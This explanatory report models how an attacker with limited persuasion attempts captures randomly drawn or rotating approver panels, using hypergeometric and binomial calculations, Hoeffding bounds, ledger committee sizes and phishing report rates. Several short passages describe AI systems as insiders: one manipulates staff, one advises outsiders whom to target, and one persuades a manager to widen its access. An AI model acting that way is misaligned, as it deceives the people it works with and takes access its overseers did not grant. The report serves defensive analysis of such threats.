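# How an attacker with limited persuasion capacity captures randomly drawn and rotating approver panels: the probability models

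## What is an attacker-budget model of an approver panel?

Many organisations require at least two people to agree to a dangerous action, such as sending a large payment or deleting the last backups, so anyone who means harm must first persuade somebody else. NIST's *SP 800-53*, the US government's catalogue of security controls, describes the smallest version of this rule, two-person control, in which a command runs only after two authorised people approve it. Larger versions require a set number of approvals from a bigger group. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) gives the example of a company that requires three executives' signatures on every cheque, so a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices to forge one.

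Suppose an organisation draws 5 approvers at random from 60 eligible staff, and an action goes ahead only if at least 3 of the 5 approve it. An attacker wants approval for an action that honest approvers would refuse, but can make only a limited number of attempts to win people over. An attacker-budget model calculates how likely the attacker is to get enough approvals, given the sizes of the groups, the number of attempts and the chance that each one works.

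The 60 people are the pool, the 5 are the panel, and the 3 approvals are the threshold. An attempt is one sustained effort to win over one person, whether it takes a single phone call or months of friendly contact. The attacker may be a person, a group or an AI system, and its budget is the number of attempts it can make, in total or per month. A captured approver is a person who will approve what the attacker wants, whether because of persuasion, a bribe or deception. Panel capture means that the panel contains at least as many captured approvers as the threshold.

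### Captured approvers and insiders

Personnel security is the field that deals with the risks of trusting one's own staff. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the field's term "insider" for someone who "betrays trust" through conduct that could do harm. The organisation shows its trust by giving someone access to things it values, and the insider exploits that access or intends to. An approver who takes a bribe is an insider by this definition.

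An approver who approves a payment because a convincing false invoice made it look legitimate has betrayed no one. But the approval still counts towards the three approvals, so the model counts this person as captured, just like the approver who took the bribe. For example, the analysis firm TRM Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), blamed the theft of $285 million from the crypto exchange Drift partly on signers whom the attackers had tricked into signing hidden authorisations in advance.

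Official definitions have moved in the same direction. NPSA, the British authority on personnel security, used to define an insider as someone who exploits legitimate access, or intends to. Since May 2023 it has used the word for anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and it accepts that an insider can do harm unintentionally. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, likewise covers harm that people do "wittingly or unwittingly". Under the newer British definition, all 60 people in the pool are insiders from their first day. That is reasonable for a security department, which has to consider everyone, but it doesn't help with counting votes. This report therefore uses "insider" in Martin and Mercer's narrower sense and "captured" for the people it counts.

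Martin and Mercer also separate insiders who act on their own from those whom an outsider manipulates or coerces. A budget of attempts describes only the second kind. An employee who already wants what the attacker wants counts as a captured approver but uses none of the budget.

### Why the budget is limited

Attempts take time. The Drift thieves spent six months posing as a trading company, according to IANS's *North Korean Hackers Use Six-Month Social Engineering Campaign to Steal $285M* (2026). Grooming time is the time from first contact until a person is captured, and a human attacker can groom only a few people at once. Attempts also take money, and they take contacts, because the attacker needs a way to reach the target and a plausible reason to talk to them. Each attempt also risks exposure, since the target may go to the security team. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by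 Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a security book by Google engineers, lists both effects among the benefits of requiring a second person's approval: the attack becomes more expensive, and an outside attacker risks detection.

The first three limits are looser for an AI attacker. It can hold many conversations at once, so ten attempts can take no longer than one, and each extra conversation costs little. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be potentially faster, cheaper and more effective than human ones. They also describe how a subverted AI system could study patterns of activity inside an organisation and advise outsiders on whom to manipulate and how. A system that already works alongside the staff needs no introduction to them. In one of Martin and Mercer's examples, an AI system persuades a manager to widen its access by claiming that it cannot do its job otherwise. Outsiders can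 use the same tools. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reported that CISA's newer guidance warns that outsiders may deceive employees with AI-generated phishing messages or deepfakes. These are expert warnings without measurements, so they give a reason to expect a larger budget but no estimate of how much larger.

The risk of exposure also limits an attacker. If it approaches sixty people at once, any of them can report it, and a single report can put all the others on their guard. Martin and Mercer list confidential reporting channels among the standard defences. A skilled AI system might write messages that arouse less suspicion, but it cannot eliminate the risk of a report while its targets remain free to talk to someone else. A human attacker may well run out of hours first, but an AI attacker's budget is more likely to be the number of people it can approach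 before one of them reports it.

Seven quantities describe the contest.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Pool | Everyone eligible to serve as an approver | 60 |
| n | Panel | The approvers who decide a request or serve a term | 5 |
| k | Threshold | Approvals that the action needs | 3 |
| B | Attacker budget | Attempts the attacker can afford | varies |
| s | Success rate | Chance that an attempt captures its target | varies |
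| r | Report rate | Chance that the target reports the attempt | varies |
| T | Term | How long a panel serves before a new one replaces it | varies |

### Probability and independence

P(capture) is the probability that an attacker captures the panel, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). If P(capture) = 0.16, an attacker who repeated the contest 100 times would win about 16 times.

Two events are independent if learning how one turned out tells you nothing about the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities. If each attempt has a success rate of 0.3, and attempts are independent, two attempts both succeed with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. (The 0.3 is an illustration and comes from no study.)

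Now let the attacker know who the five panel members are and make one attempt on each. It needs three successes or more.

- Exactly three: a particular three fall and the other two hold out with probability 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.01323. There are 10 ways to pick which three, which gives 0.1323.
- Exactly four: 5 ways, each with probability 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.00567, which gives 0.02835.
- All five: 0.3⁵ = 0.00243.

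The sum is 0.163, or about one chance in six. In general, the probability of exactly j successes in n attempts is C(n, j) × sʲ × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. P(capture) is the sum of these terms from j = k to j = n.

P(capture) depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose the attacker has one argument that convinces every member of the panel with probability 0.3 and otherwise convinces none of them. Each member is as likely to be captured as before, but P(capture) is now 0.3, nearly double. An argument, channel or circumstance that captures many approvers together is a common cause, and a model that treats attempts as independent leaves it out.

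The random draw is not independent from seat to seat either, although this matters less. Each person has a 5/60, or one in 12, chance of sitting on the panel. The chance that two given people both sit on it is 5/60 × 4/59, or one in 177. Multiplying 1/12 by itself would give one in 144, which is too high because once the first person has a seat, only four seats remain for the other 59 people.

### Capture and blocking

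A panel can fail by approving a harmful action or by refusing a legitimate one. An attacker blocks a legitimate action by getting enough members to withhold approval. If the action needs k approvals from n members, blocking it takes n − k + 1 members, since that leaves only k − 1 who could approve.

Each one-vote increase in the approval threshold means the attacker must persuade one more member to capture the panel and one fewer to block it. The figures below are for a panel of five whose members the attacker knows, with one independent attempt on each member and an illustrative success rate of 0.3 for either aim.

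| Threshold | People needed to capture | People needed to block | P(capture) | P(blocking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.832 | 0.002 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.472 | 0.031 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.472 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.832 |

Requiring unanimity makes capture hard, but it also lets any single member block every approval, and Shamir warned that giving each member a veto can paralyse a group. For protecting cryptographic keys he favoured n = 2k − 1, where capturing an approval and blocking one take the same number of members. In a 3-of-5 panel, which fits this rule, an attacker who controls two members cannot get an approval, and two members can fall ill or turn obstructive without stopping the organisation's work.

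The right balance depends on the action. If an action is dangerous and can always wait, a wrongful refusal does little harm, so a higher threshold makes sense. When lives depend on a quick response, refusing or even delaying the action may be worse than wrongly approving it, and NIST tells organisations to weigh this risk before they adopt two-person control.

### What the attacker knows

We calculated the 16% above by assuming that the attacker knows its five targets. Whether it knows them depends on how the organisation selects the panel and when it reveals the names.

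**The panel is fixed and known.** The same five people always decide, and their names are in the staff directory. The attacker spends its whole budget on them and ignores the other 55 people in the pool.

**An attacker can wait until the organisation has drawn and announced the panel.** *Multi-party Quantum Computation*, a 2001 thesis in cryptography, gives this as its example of an "adaptive" adversary, one that lets the participants choose a small group and then corrupts its members. The same problem shaped Algorand, a digital ledger that randomly chosen users maintain. Chen and Micali point out in *Algorand* (2016) that an adversary too weak to corrupt a third of all users can still corrupt every member of a small group drawn from them.

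Chen and Micali's adversary corrupts people instantly, which no real persuader can do. *Dynamic Probabilistic Reliable Broadcast* (2023) describes a more realistic "slow adaptive adversary", which can pick a new target at any moment but gains control of it only after the honest participants have completed a set number of further rounds. That delay corresponds to grooming time. An attacker who needs six weeks to win someone over has almost no time to influence a panel that is announced on Monday and decides on Tuesday, but has plenty of time to influence one that serves for a year.

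**The organisation draws the panel and keeps it secret until the panel decides.** In Algorand, members learn privately that they have been chosen and reveal it only by sending their message, which an adversary can then no longer change. *Secret Quorums* (Perion, Tucci-Piergiovanni and Bazzi, 2024) explains that an attacker who cannot tell who is on the panel can do no better than corrupt people at random, and so is no better off than one who had to choose every target before the draw. The paper's limit on how well an attacker can guess the members also applies to the example. Suppose the attacker has already captured 6 of the 60 people, and all six report that they are not on the panel. The five seats then lie among the other 54, and each person's chance of holding one has risen only from 8.3% to 9.3%.

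Secrecy is harder to keep among coworkers than among computers. Perion and colleagues note that members in systems like Algorand reveal themselves as they vote, so a fast enough attacker can go after them before the vote takes effect. Perion and colleagues' own design hides the voters even after the vote. An office has a slower version of this problem if approvals arrive over several days in a shared system, because the early voters are visible while the request is still open. Panel members may also tell coworkers that they are serving, which cryptography can't prevent.

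### What the models leave out

Every model of this kind assumes that the attacker needs real approvals from real panel members. Perion and colleagues state explicitly that the adversary in their protocol can neither forge a signature nor find an honest participant's private key. Actual attackers are not restricted in this way. Barrett and colleagues describe the usual weak point, which is that all the approvers use the same kind of centrally managed workstation. An intruder who can break into one can perhaps break into all of them, and then doesn't need to persuade anyone. Their remedy is a further confirmation on a separate, hardened device.

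There are also legitimate ways round a panel. Barrett and colleagues recommend a "breakglass" mechanism for emergencies, which bypasses the authorisation system completely, and NIST allows an audited override when human life or a critical mission is at stake. An attacker who can reach such a mechanism, or persuade someone to use it, doesn't need to capture the panel.

P(capture) is therefore a lower bound on the chance that a determined attacker succeeds. If the attacker has a 5% chance of bypassing the panel, independently of what happens on it, cutting P(capture) from 1% to 0.1% lowers the overall risk only from about 6.0% to 5.1%. In that case, the organisation would have done better to examine the override.

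The simplest models also treat people as more consistent than they are. They assume that an uncaptured approver always refuses the harmful request and that a captured one stays captured. Barrett and colleagues doubt the first assumption, because an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing at their desk. An attacker that has enough seniority, or imitates it well, may therefore get approvals from people it never tried to capture.

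## How much protection does a random draw from a pool give?

Suppose that an attacker has captured 12 of the 60 people in the pool before the organisation draws its panel of five. A fifth of the pool is captured, so the attacker can expect one seat, and it needs three. It gets them only if the draw happens to favour it. Every possible panel is equally likely, so the chance of that is the number of panels that suit the attacker divided by the number of all panels. (The 12 is an illustration, like the other counts of captured people in the running example.)

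### Counting the panels

There are C(60, 5) = 5,461,512 ways to choose 5 people from 60. We count the panels with exactly three captured members by choosing 3 of the 12 captured people and 2 of the 48 others. We count panels with four or five captured members the same way.

- Exactly three: C(12, 3) × C(48, 2) = 220 × 1,128 = 248,160 panels.
- Exactly four: C(12, 4) × 48 = 495 × 48 = 23,760 panels.
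- All five: C(12, 5) = 792 panels.

That makes 272,712 panels, and 272,712 / 5,461,512 = 0.0499. P(capture) is about 5.0%, or one in twenty.

In general, if c people in the pool are captured, P(capture) is the sum of C(c, j) × C(N − c, n − j) / C(N, n) from j = k to j = n. The terms follow the hypergeometric distribution, which applies to any draw without replacement from a group whose members either have some property or lack it. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (George, 2024) gives the example of a vendor who asks 5 of 10 customers whether they liked a product. If 7 of the 10 did, the chance that all 5 the vendor asks are satisfied is 21/252, or about 8%.

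The risk climbs steeply with the number of captured people. For a 3-of-5 panel from a pool of 60:

| Captured people in the pool | P(capture) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.54% |
| 12 | 5.0% |
| 18 | 15.4% |
| 24 | 31.1% |
| 30 | 50% |

Increasing the number of captured people in the pool from 6 to 12 multiplies the risk of a captured panel by nine. When the attacker holds half the pool, that risk is 50%.

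With a fixed panel whose members the attacker knows, five attempts with a success rate of 0.3 gave the attacker a 16% chance. If it has to make the same five attempts before the draw, on people it picks blindly from the pool of 60, its chance is about 0.008%, or one in 13,000. To get back to 16%, it would have to approach all 60 people, so that it had made one attempt on every eventual panel member, as it did with the fixed panel. The draw therefore raises the number of attempts needed for equal odds from n to N, here by a factor of 12. This comparison leaves out the risk that one of the 60 reports the approach, which favours the defender further.

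### Enlarging the pool

If the pool doubles to 120 and the number of captured people stays at 12, there are C(120, 5) = 190,578,024 possible panels. The attacker wins with 220 × 5,778 + 495 × 108 + 792 = 1,325,412 of them, or 0.70%, so doubling the pool cuts the risk by a factor of about seven.

The attacker needs captured people in several seats at once. The chance that three particular seats all go to captured people is 12/60 × 11/59 × 10/58, or roughly (c/N)³, and there are 10 ways to pick the three seats. For small captured shares, then, P(capture) is roughly C(n, k) × (c/N)ᵏ, and doubling N divides it by about 2ᵏ. That is a factor of eight with a threshold of three, compared with two for a single approver.

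The rule gives a crude estimate of the risk itself, 8.0% for the pool of 60 and 1.0% for the pool of 120, when the exact values are 5.0% and 0.70%. Part of the excess arises because the rule counts a panel with four captured members four times, once for each trio it contains. But the rule predicts the effect of a bigger pool quite well. It predicts that doubling the pool divides the risk by 8. The exact risk falls by a factor of 7.2 with the first doubling and 7.6 with the second, to 240 people.

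All of this depends on c staying put, which is a claim about the attacker. It is reasonable if the attacker can afford, say, 40 attempts at a success rate of 0.3, because it will then capture about 12 people however many there are to choose from. It is wrong if one message can go to everybody. The captured share then stays the same as the pool grows, and the extra people buy nothing:

| Pool | P(capture) if 12 people are captured | P(capture) if 20% of the pool is captured |
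|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30.4% | 4.1% |
| 60 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 120 | 0.70% | 5.4% |
| 240 | 0.09% | 5.6% |

The figures in the right-hand column even rise slightly as the pool grows, towards a limit of 5.8%. In a small pool, each captured person who takes a seat leaves noticeably fewer captured people for the remaining seats, which makes the attacker's task slightly harder. This effect disappears in a large pool. An attacker that can hold extra conversations with almost no effort or expense, as an AI system might, is better described by figures nearer the right-hand column until reports start to limit it.

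Enlarging the pool helps only if the newcomers lower the captured share, so it also matters who joins. Suppose the organisation adds 60 contractors to its 60 staff. If the attacker captures 11 of the contractors, P(capture) is 4.8%, slightly lower than before. If the attacker captures 12, P(capture) is 5.4%, which is higher than before. If contractors are twice as easy to win over as staff, so that the attacker captures 24 of them, the attacker holds 36 of the 120 people and P(capture) is 15.9%, three times what it was before the contractors joined.

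### The binomial approximation and Hoeffding's bound

Many published calculations use the binomial formula instead of the hypergeometric one. It is simpler because it treats every seat as an independent draw with probability c/N of going to a captured person. For the pool of 60, it gives 5.8%, while the exact value is 5.0%. *How to generate a fault-resilient network at a lower cost* (2023) says the approximation should be accurate when the committee is small and both the pool and the number of adversaries are large.

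The last of those conditions is easy to overlook. With 12 captured people, the binomial figure is 16% too high for a pool of 60 and 23% too high for a pool of 120, so the larger pool makes the approximation worse. The exact formula has 12 × 11 × 10 where the binomial has 12 × 12 × 12, and adding honest people to the pool doesn't change that. As the pool grows with the number captured fixed at 12, the binomial's overstatement of the risk approaches 31%, though overstating the risk is the safer error in a security estimate.

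A bound is a different kind of shortcut, a number that the true risk can't exceed. The best known one here comes from the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. Let t be the gap between the threshold and the captured share, both as fractions, so t = k/n − c/N. Then, as long as t is positive,

P(capture) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Hoeffding showed that his inequality holds for draws without replacement as well as for independent draws, and Luh and Pippenger (2011) give a new proof of this in *Martingale Couplings and Bounds on the Tails of Probability Distributions*. In the example, t = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the bound is e^(−1.6), or 20%, which is four times the true risk.

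George gives two tighter versions of the simple bound. One keeps the full expression that the simple bound comes from, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The other, due to Serfling, corrects for the size of the pool, which the simple bound ignores.

| Method | N = 60, c = 12 | N = 120, c = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (hypergeometric) | 5.0% | 0.70% |
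| Binomial approximation | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| C(n, k) × (c/N)ᵏ | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Kullback–Leibler bound | 14.8% | 2.3% |
| Serfling's bound | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding's simple bound | 20.2% | 8.2% |

A spreadsheet can compute the top row for a panel of five, so the bottom rows aren't needed there. Hoeffding's bound is useful for showing what the risk depends on. For a given gap, the bound falls exponentially as the panel grows, and the exponent is proportional to the square of the gap.

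### Recomputing a published jury example

Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, propose that randomly drawn juries settle disputes over whether online content is true, with money at stake on both sides. They use Hoeffding's bound to argue that colluding jurors will rarely win a majority. Their version uses the gap between one half and p, the colluding share of the pool. For p = 0.1, the probability that colluders win a majority on a jury of n is at most e^(−0.32n).

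With 21 jurors that is e^(−6.72), or 0.12%, which agrees with the paper's "below 0.2%". With 43 jurors it is e^(−13.76), or about 0.0001%, which is more than two and a half times the paper's "below 0.00004%". The paper's appendix has a slightly larger gap, because a majority of 43 is 22 and 22/43 is a little more than a half. That gap gives 0.000047%, which is still above the printed figure.

The error doesn't affect the argument, because the bound is so loose. The paper also tabulates exact values, and for 21 jurors the true risk is 0.00013%, about 1/900 of the bound. For 43 jurors the table gives only an upper limit of one in ten billion, while the binomial formula gives about one in 80 billion. The table is also more reliable than the text for 11 jurors. The text gives the risk as about 1.36%, but the table gives 0.03%, which direct calculation confirms.

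Barbosa and colleagues also conclude that once a jury has 21 members, enlarging the pool has a negligible effect. This is true in their model because they fix the colluding share at 10%, as in the right-hand column of the pool table above. If the number of colluders is fixed instead, doubling the pool halves the colluding share. In their table, halving the share from 10% to 5% cuts the risk for 21 jurors by a factor of about 1,300. Their exact figures match a pool of 10,000. In a pool of 100, a 10% share is ten colluders, who could never fill the 11 seats they need, so the risk would be zero.

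### Committee sizes in distributed ledgers

Engineers of distributed ledgers have done these calculations more often than anyone else. A ledger such as a blockchain runs on many computers, called nodes, whose operators don't trust one another. Having every node check every transaction is slow, so some designs split the nodes at random into committees and give each one part of the work. The design must then prevent an attacker who controls a quarter of all nodes from gaining control of any committee.

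Dang, Dinh and colleagues (2018) use the hypergeometric formula to calculate committee sizes in *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding*. They assume the attacker holds 25% of the nodes and cap the chance of a bad committee at 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The standard voting protocol works only while fewer than a third of a committee's members are hostile, so each committee needs more than 600 members. Their design uses secure hardware to stop a node from sending contradictory messages to different members. This raises the tolerance to just under half, so a committee of about 80 is enough.

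So moving the tolerance from a third to a half shrinks the committee more than sevenfold. The hostile share of a committee averages 25%, and its typical deviation from that average (one standard deviation, for a large pool) shrinks with the square root of the committee's size. In a committee of 80, the typical deviation is 4.8 percentage points, and a hostile half is 25 points above the average, or about five deviations. With a tolerance of one third, the gap is only 8.3 points. To make that gap equally hard to cross, the typical deviation must fall to about 1.8 points, which takes some 600 members.

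Hoeffding's bound contains the same relation. Setting it equal to a target failure chance δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2t²).

For δ = 2⁻²⁰, this gives 998 members when the gap is 1/12 and 111 when it is 1/4. Both figures are higher than the exact ones, as expected, but tripling the gap still makes the committee many times smaller.

Other designs follow the same pattern. *Blockene* (Satija, Mehra and colleagues, 2020), a blockchain that runs on smartphones, requires two-thirds of each committee to be honest. It uses an expected committee size of 2,000 for a network in which up to 25% of users are corrupt, and the paper notes that the size has to grow with the corrupt share. A corrupt share of 30% would narrow the gap from 8.3 points to 3.3, which by the inverse-square relation would make the committee about six times as large. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026), a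 system for training machine-learning models across many computers, comes with a proof that a committee size proportional to log(n)/t² is sufficient, where n is the number of participants.

A random draw can protect against even a powerful attacker if the share of the panel they need is well above their share of the pool. eth2book.info's *Part 2*, a technical guide to the Ethereum blockchain, considers an attacker who controls a third of the network and needs two-thirds of a committee. With 109 members, the chance of this is below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, and Ethereum's designers set the target at 128. A contributor to the forum thread *Strict voting threshold (e.g. 99%) instead of 2/3?* suggested that requiring 42 approvals out of 50 would protect against such an attacker as well as requiring 90 out of 135. But the smaller committee is easier to block, because nine members are enough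 to stop it and an attacker with a third of the network would almost always have nine.

These published sizes also need checking. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) puts the chance that an attacker with 1,333 of 4,000 nodes wins half of a 240-member committee at less than 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, which roughly matches the hypergeometric formula. But the paper also gives a general upper bound of e^(−c/12), where c is the committee size. For the same committee, this comes to 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the probability it is supposed to limit, so the bound is wrong. The correct exponent is closer to −c/17.

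These numbers don't carry over to human panels, most obviously because the pool in the example has only 60 people. The 3-of-5 panel has a wider gap than any of the ledgers, 40 points, but it is still captured one time in twenty because the makeup of a five-person panel can easily differ from that of the pool. A 12-of-20 panel from the same pool would reduce that to one in 11 million, but every request would take up the time of a third of the pool. People have to read what they are approving, so they can't vote every few minutes as computers can.

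A less obvious obstacle is that nobody knows c. Ledger designers assume a hostile share and make it expensive to exceed, for example by tying each vote to money or to a separate phone. An organisation can't limit the captured share of its staff this way. Even if it had a perfect test for captured people and gave it to a random 30 of the 60, George's formula for confidence intervals would guarantee the total only to within about 11 people either way, at 95% confidence. The formula is conservative, but no such test exists. Since 18 captured people instead of 12 would triple the risk, a calculated figure of one in 11 million is a poor guide to the real danger. A single argument that wins over many people at once could easily be a thousand times more likely than that.

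### What the draw must satisfy

The hypergeometric formula assumes that every panel is equally likely whatever the attacker does, and that the same people are captured before and after the draw. Either assumption can fail in a real draw.

An attacker who can predict the draw faces a known panel. eth2book.info warns that if committee assignments could be calculated long in advance, an attacker might time the entry and exit of its own nodes to gain a majority in some committees. A duty rota published in January for the whole year gives an attacker the same opportunity, even if the names were drawn at random.

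Influence over the draw is just as bad. Suppose a captured administrator can quietly discard a draw and run it again. If each draw has a 0.05 probability of favouring the attacker, the chance of getting at least one suitable panel in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Dang and colleagues prevent repeated draws by letting each node's secure hardware produce a random number only once per period. Satija and colleagues make new members wait 40 blocks before they may serve, because an attacker who knew the random number in advance could otherwise create new identities until it found some that the number would select. An office can do the equivalent by fixing the list of eligible people before anyone generates the random number.

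People who decline to serve can also bias a fair draw. If half the honest members excuse themselves and captured members never do, the organisation is in effect drawing from 24 honest people and 12 captured ones, and P(capture) rises from 5.0% to 19.5%. Random selection from volunteers inherently has this weakness, because the attacker's people will always volunteer.

The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, draws the voting members of its Nominating Committee at random from eligible volunteers, and one of its documents has an appendix of capture calculations for that committee. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, describes a way to make the draw that lets anyone check it was unbiased. An organisation could use a similar method by publishing a numbered list of its pool and announcing that next Saturday's lottery numbers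 will decide who serves.

The IETF also allows no more than two of the members drawn to share a primary affiliation. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Discussion of draft-ietf-elegy-rfc8989bis and IETF 115* called this rule useful background for discussing the probability of capture. In the running example, a limit of two per department would reduce P(capture) from 5.0% to zero if all 12 captured people worked in one department, but would barely change it if they were spread across the organisation.

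The remaining assumption is that capture stops when the draw happens. Touat and colleagues assume this outright, since their attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol starts and can't switch targets later. Dang and colleagues allow a slow adaptive adversary and reshuffle the committees periodically to counter it. Satija and colleagues accept a window of a few minutes in which the attacker can identify the members. They argue that the attacker would still struggle to offer bribes, because phone networks make it hard to message a member and the app ignores unsolicited traffic, and that honest members would not seek bribes.

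An office panel that serves for months gives the attacker much more time to persuade its members after the draw, and they are easy to contact. With 12 captured people in the pool, 21% of draws put exactly two of them on the panel. The attacker then needs one more vote and knows which three members to try to persuade.

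## How many people can an attacker win over before someone reports it?

If each attempt captures its target with probability s, an attacker who makes B attempts on different people can expect about sB captures. At an illustrative success rate of 0.4, the attacker would have to approach 30 people, half the pool, to expect the 12 captures in the running example.

The attacker captures 12 people on average, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 2.7, so anything from 9 to 15 is common. This variation helps the attacker slightly, because three extra captures raise its chances by more than three fewer would lower them. P(capture) is 2.1% with 9 captured people in the pool and 9.4% with 15, and the average of the two is 5.8%, a little above the 5.0% for exactly 12.

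The full calculation depends on how many of the 30 approached people end up on the panel. The draw seats three of them with probability 0.323, four with probability 0.151 and five with probability 0.026. The chance that at least three of those seated are captured is 0.064, 0.179 and 0.317 respectively. Multiplying each pair of probabilities and adding the results gives 5.6%. The difference from 5.0% is small enough to ignore in what follows.

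### When one report ends the attack

Each attempt can end in three ways. The attacker captures the target (probability s), the target reports the attacker (probability r), or the target refuses and tells nobody (probability 1 − s − r). Suppose a single report ends the attack, because the organisation then cancels the suspicious request and questions everyone the attacker has contacted. The attacker then has to make all its captures before the first report.

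Silent refusals cost the attacker time, but they don't affect which comes first. Of the attempts that end in either a capture or a report, a share s/(s + r) end in a capture, and the attacker needs c of those in a row. Its chance of reaching c captures is therefore

(s/(s + r))ᶜ.

With s = 0.4 and r = 0.05, the share is 8/9, and (8/9)¹² is 0.243. An attacker that would almost certainly have made its 12 captures now makes them about 24% of the time. On average, it makes s/r = 8 captures before the first report.

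### A known panel and a random draw

An attacker that knows the five panel members needs only three captures. It approaches the members one by one and stops when it has three. It can afford up to two silent refusals along the way, and there are 3 ways to place one refusal before the final capture and 6 ways to place two. Its chance of success is

0.4³ × (1 + 3 × 0.55 + 6 × 0.55²) = 0.286,

or about 29%. Without any reporting it would be 31.7%, so reporting hardly protects a known panel at all.

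An attacker that must win people over before a random draw needs to capture about 12 members of the pool. Its chance of doing so before someone reports it is 0.243. The hypergeometric formula then gives a 0.050 chance that the draw puts enough of them on the panel, so the attacker's overall chance is 0.243 × 0.050, or about 1.2%.

The draw makes reporting more effective because it forces the attacker to expose itself to many more people. At a report rate of 5%, five approaches all go unreported 77% of the time, but 30 approaches go unreported only 21% of the time. The effect is stronger when people report more often:

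| Report rate | Known panel of five | Attacker reaches 12 captures | Random draw from 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | about 100% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 31.1% | 74% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 28.6% | 24% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 25.6% | 6.9% | 0.34% |
| 20% | 20.2% | 0.8% | 0.04% |

Without reporting, the random draw is about six times as safe as the known panel. It is 24 times as safe with a report rate of 5%, and 75 times with 10%.

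At a 5% report rate, the attacker's best target is 21 captures rather than twelve. Each further capture risks another report but also improves the odds in the draw. Aiming for 21 gives the attacker a 1.9% chance of success, so the advantage of the draw over the known panel is about a factor of 15.

The comparison also assumes that the attacker can't reach the panel members after the draw. If it can, it will target them directly instead of the pool, and the 29% figure applies.

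### How often people report

The 5% report rate is an assumption. The closest measurements come from phishing exercises, in which an employer sends its own staff fake scam emails and records what they do. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes one of the largest, in which a company sent eight such emails to each of 14,733 employees between July 2019 and October 2020. The employees had a button in their email program for reporting suspicious emails, and they reported 11,035 of the 117,864 fake ones, or 9.4%. People who used computers all day reported 22%, while branch staff who mostly worked in one specialised program reported 7.6%.

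Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a US university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. The staff reported 5.6% of them. Training may raise that rate considerably. According to the security company DomainTools, Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches gave a reporting rate of about 21% among recently trained users, against a base rate of 5%. If approvers reported 21% of the attempts that matter, the attacker's chance against the random draw would fall from 1.2% to about 0.03%. Recently trained users may differ from the rest in other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap.

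Praise also seems to encourage reporting. In *Phishing in Organizations*, half of the employees were told when they had correctly reported a malicious email, and those who received this feedback went on to report more. The researchers saw no sign that people tired of reporting over the 15-month study.

We can divide the success rates in these exercises by the report rates to get the number of successes per report. Hydari and colleagues found that staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails, so a phisher could expect about 2.2 clicks per report. In the company study, employees did something dangerous, such as entering a password, in response to 4.1% of the emails, which is 0.44 successes per report. The running example has 8 captures per report, which is generous to the attacker by the standard of phishing.

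However, phishing is a poor proxy for winning over an approver. A phishing target gets one impersonal email from a stranger and can report it with one click, without accusing anyone they know. An approver who reports a colleague, or someone they have been friendly with for several months, has to explain the relationship and may be wrong about the person. People would probably be less willing to do that.

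Bribery experiments come closer to the right kind of decision, but the person who reports is usually a bystander. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues ran an online bribery game with 2,506 participants in nine countries for *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*. An investor could offer a bribe to a public servant, and if the public servant accepted, a third player lost 15 points. In some games a fourth player, the monitor, could give up 5 of their 35 points to report the offer, and the investor then had a 50% chance of losing 20 points.

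The presence of a monitor cut the share of investors who offered a bribe by about 10 percentage points, even though a selfish monitor would never report. Investors who expected the monitor to report were about 20 points less likely to offer a bribe, and once the analysis controlled for that belief, the monitor's presence made no further difference.

So reporting can also deter attempts, which the formula above leaves out. I would not rely on deterrence for the attackers considered here. The investor in the game pays the fine, whereas an outsider with a false identity loses only that identity, and punishment may not deter an AI system at all.

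Alysandratos and colleagues also found that monitors were 5 to 7 points less likely to report an investor from their own country. If sharing a nationality makes people more lenient, sharing an office might well do so too. None of these studies measured how often approvers report attempts to win them over, which is the number needed for the model.

### What has to happen after a report

The model assumes that the organisation believes the first report. In the company study, employees also reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise, and 82% of those were harmless or ordinary spam. The company coped because software sorted the reports and people had to decide only 689 cases. No such software exists for reports about how someone behaves, such as a supplier's new representative being oddly friendly.

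If the security team dismisses half of all true reports, the effective report rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the attacker's chance against the random draw doubles to 2.4%. If the team acts only on the second report, the attacker reaches 12 captures 57% of the time instead of 24%, and its overall chance is 2.8%. Such caution at least doubles the attacker's chance, but even 2.8% is far below the 29% chance it has without the random draw.

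The attacker's chance of success also depends on what the report stops. If the report prevents further approaches but leaves the people already captured undiscovered, an attacker that works through the pool one person at a time keeps those people. Its chance of success then rises only from 1.2% to 1.7%.

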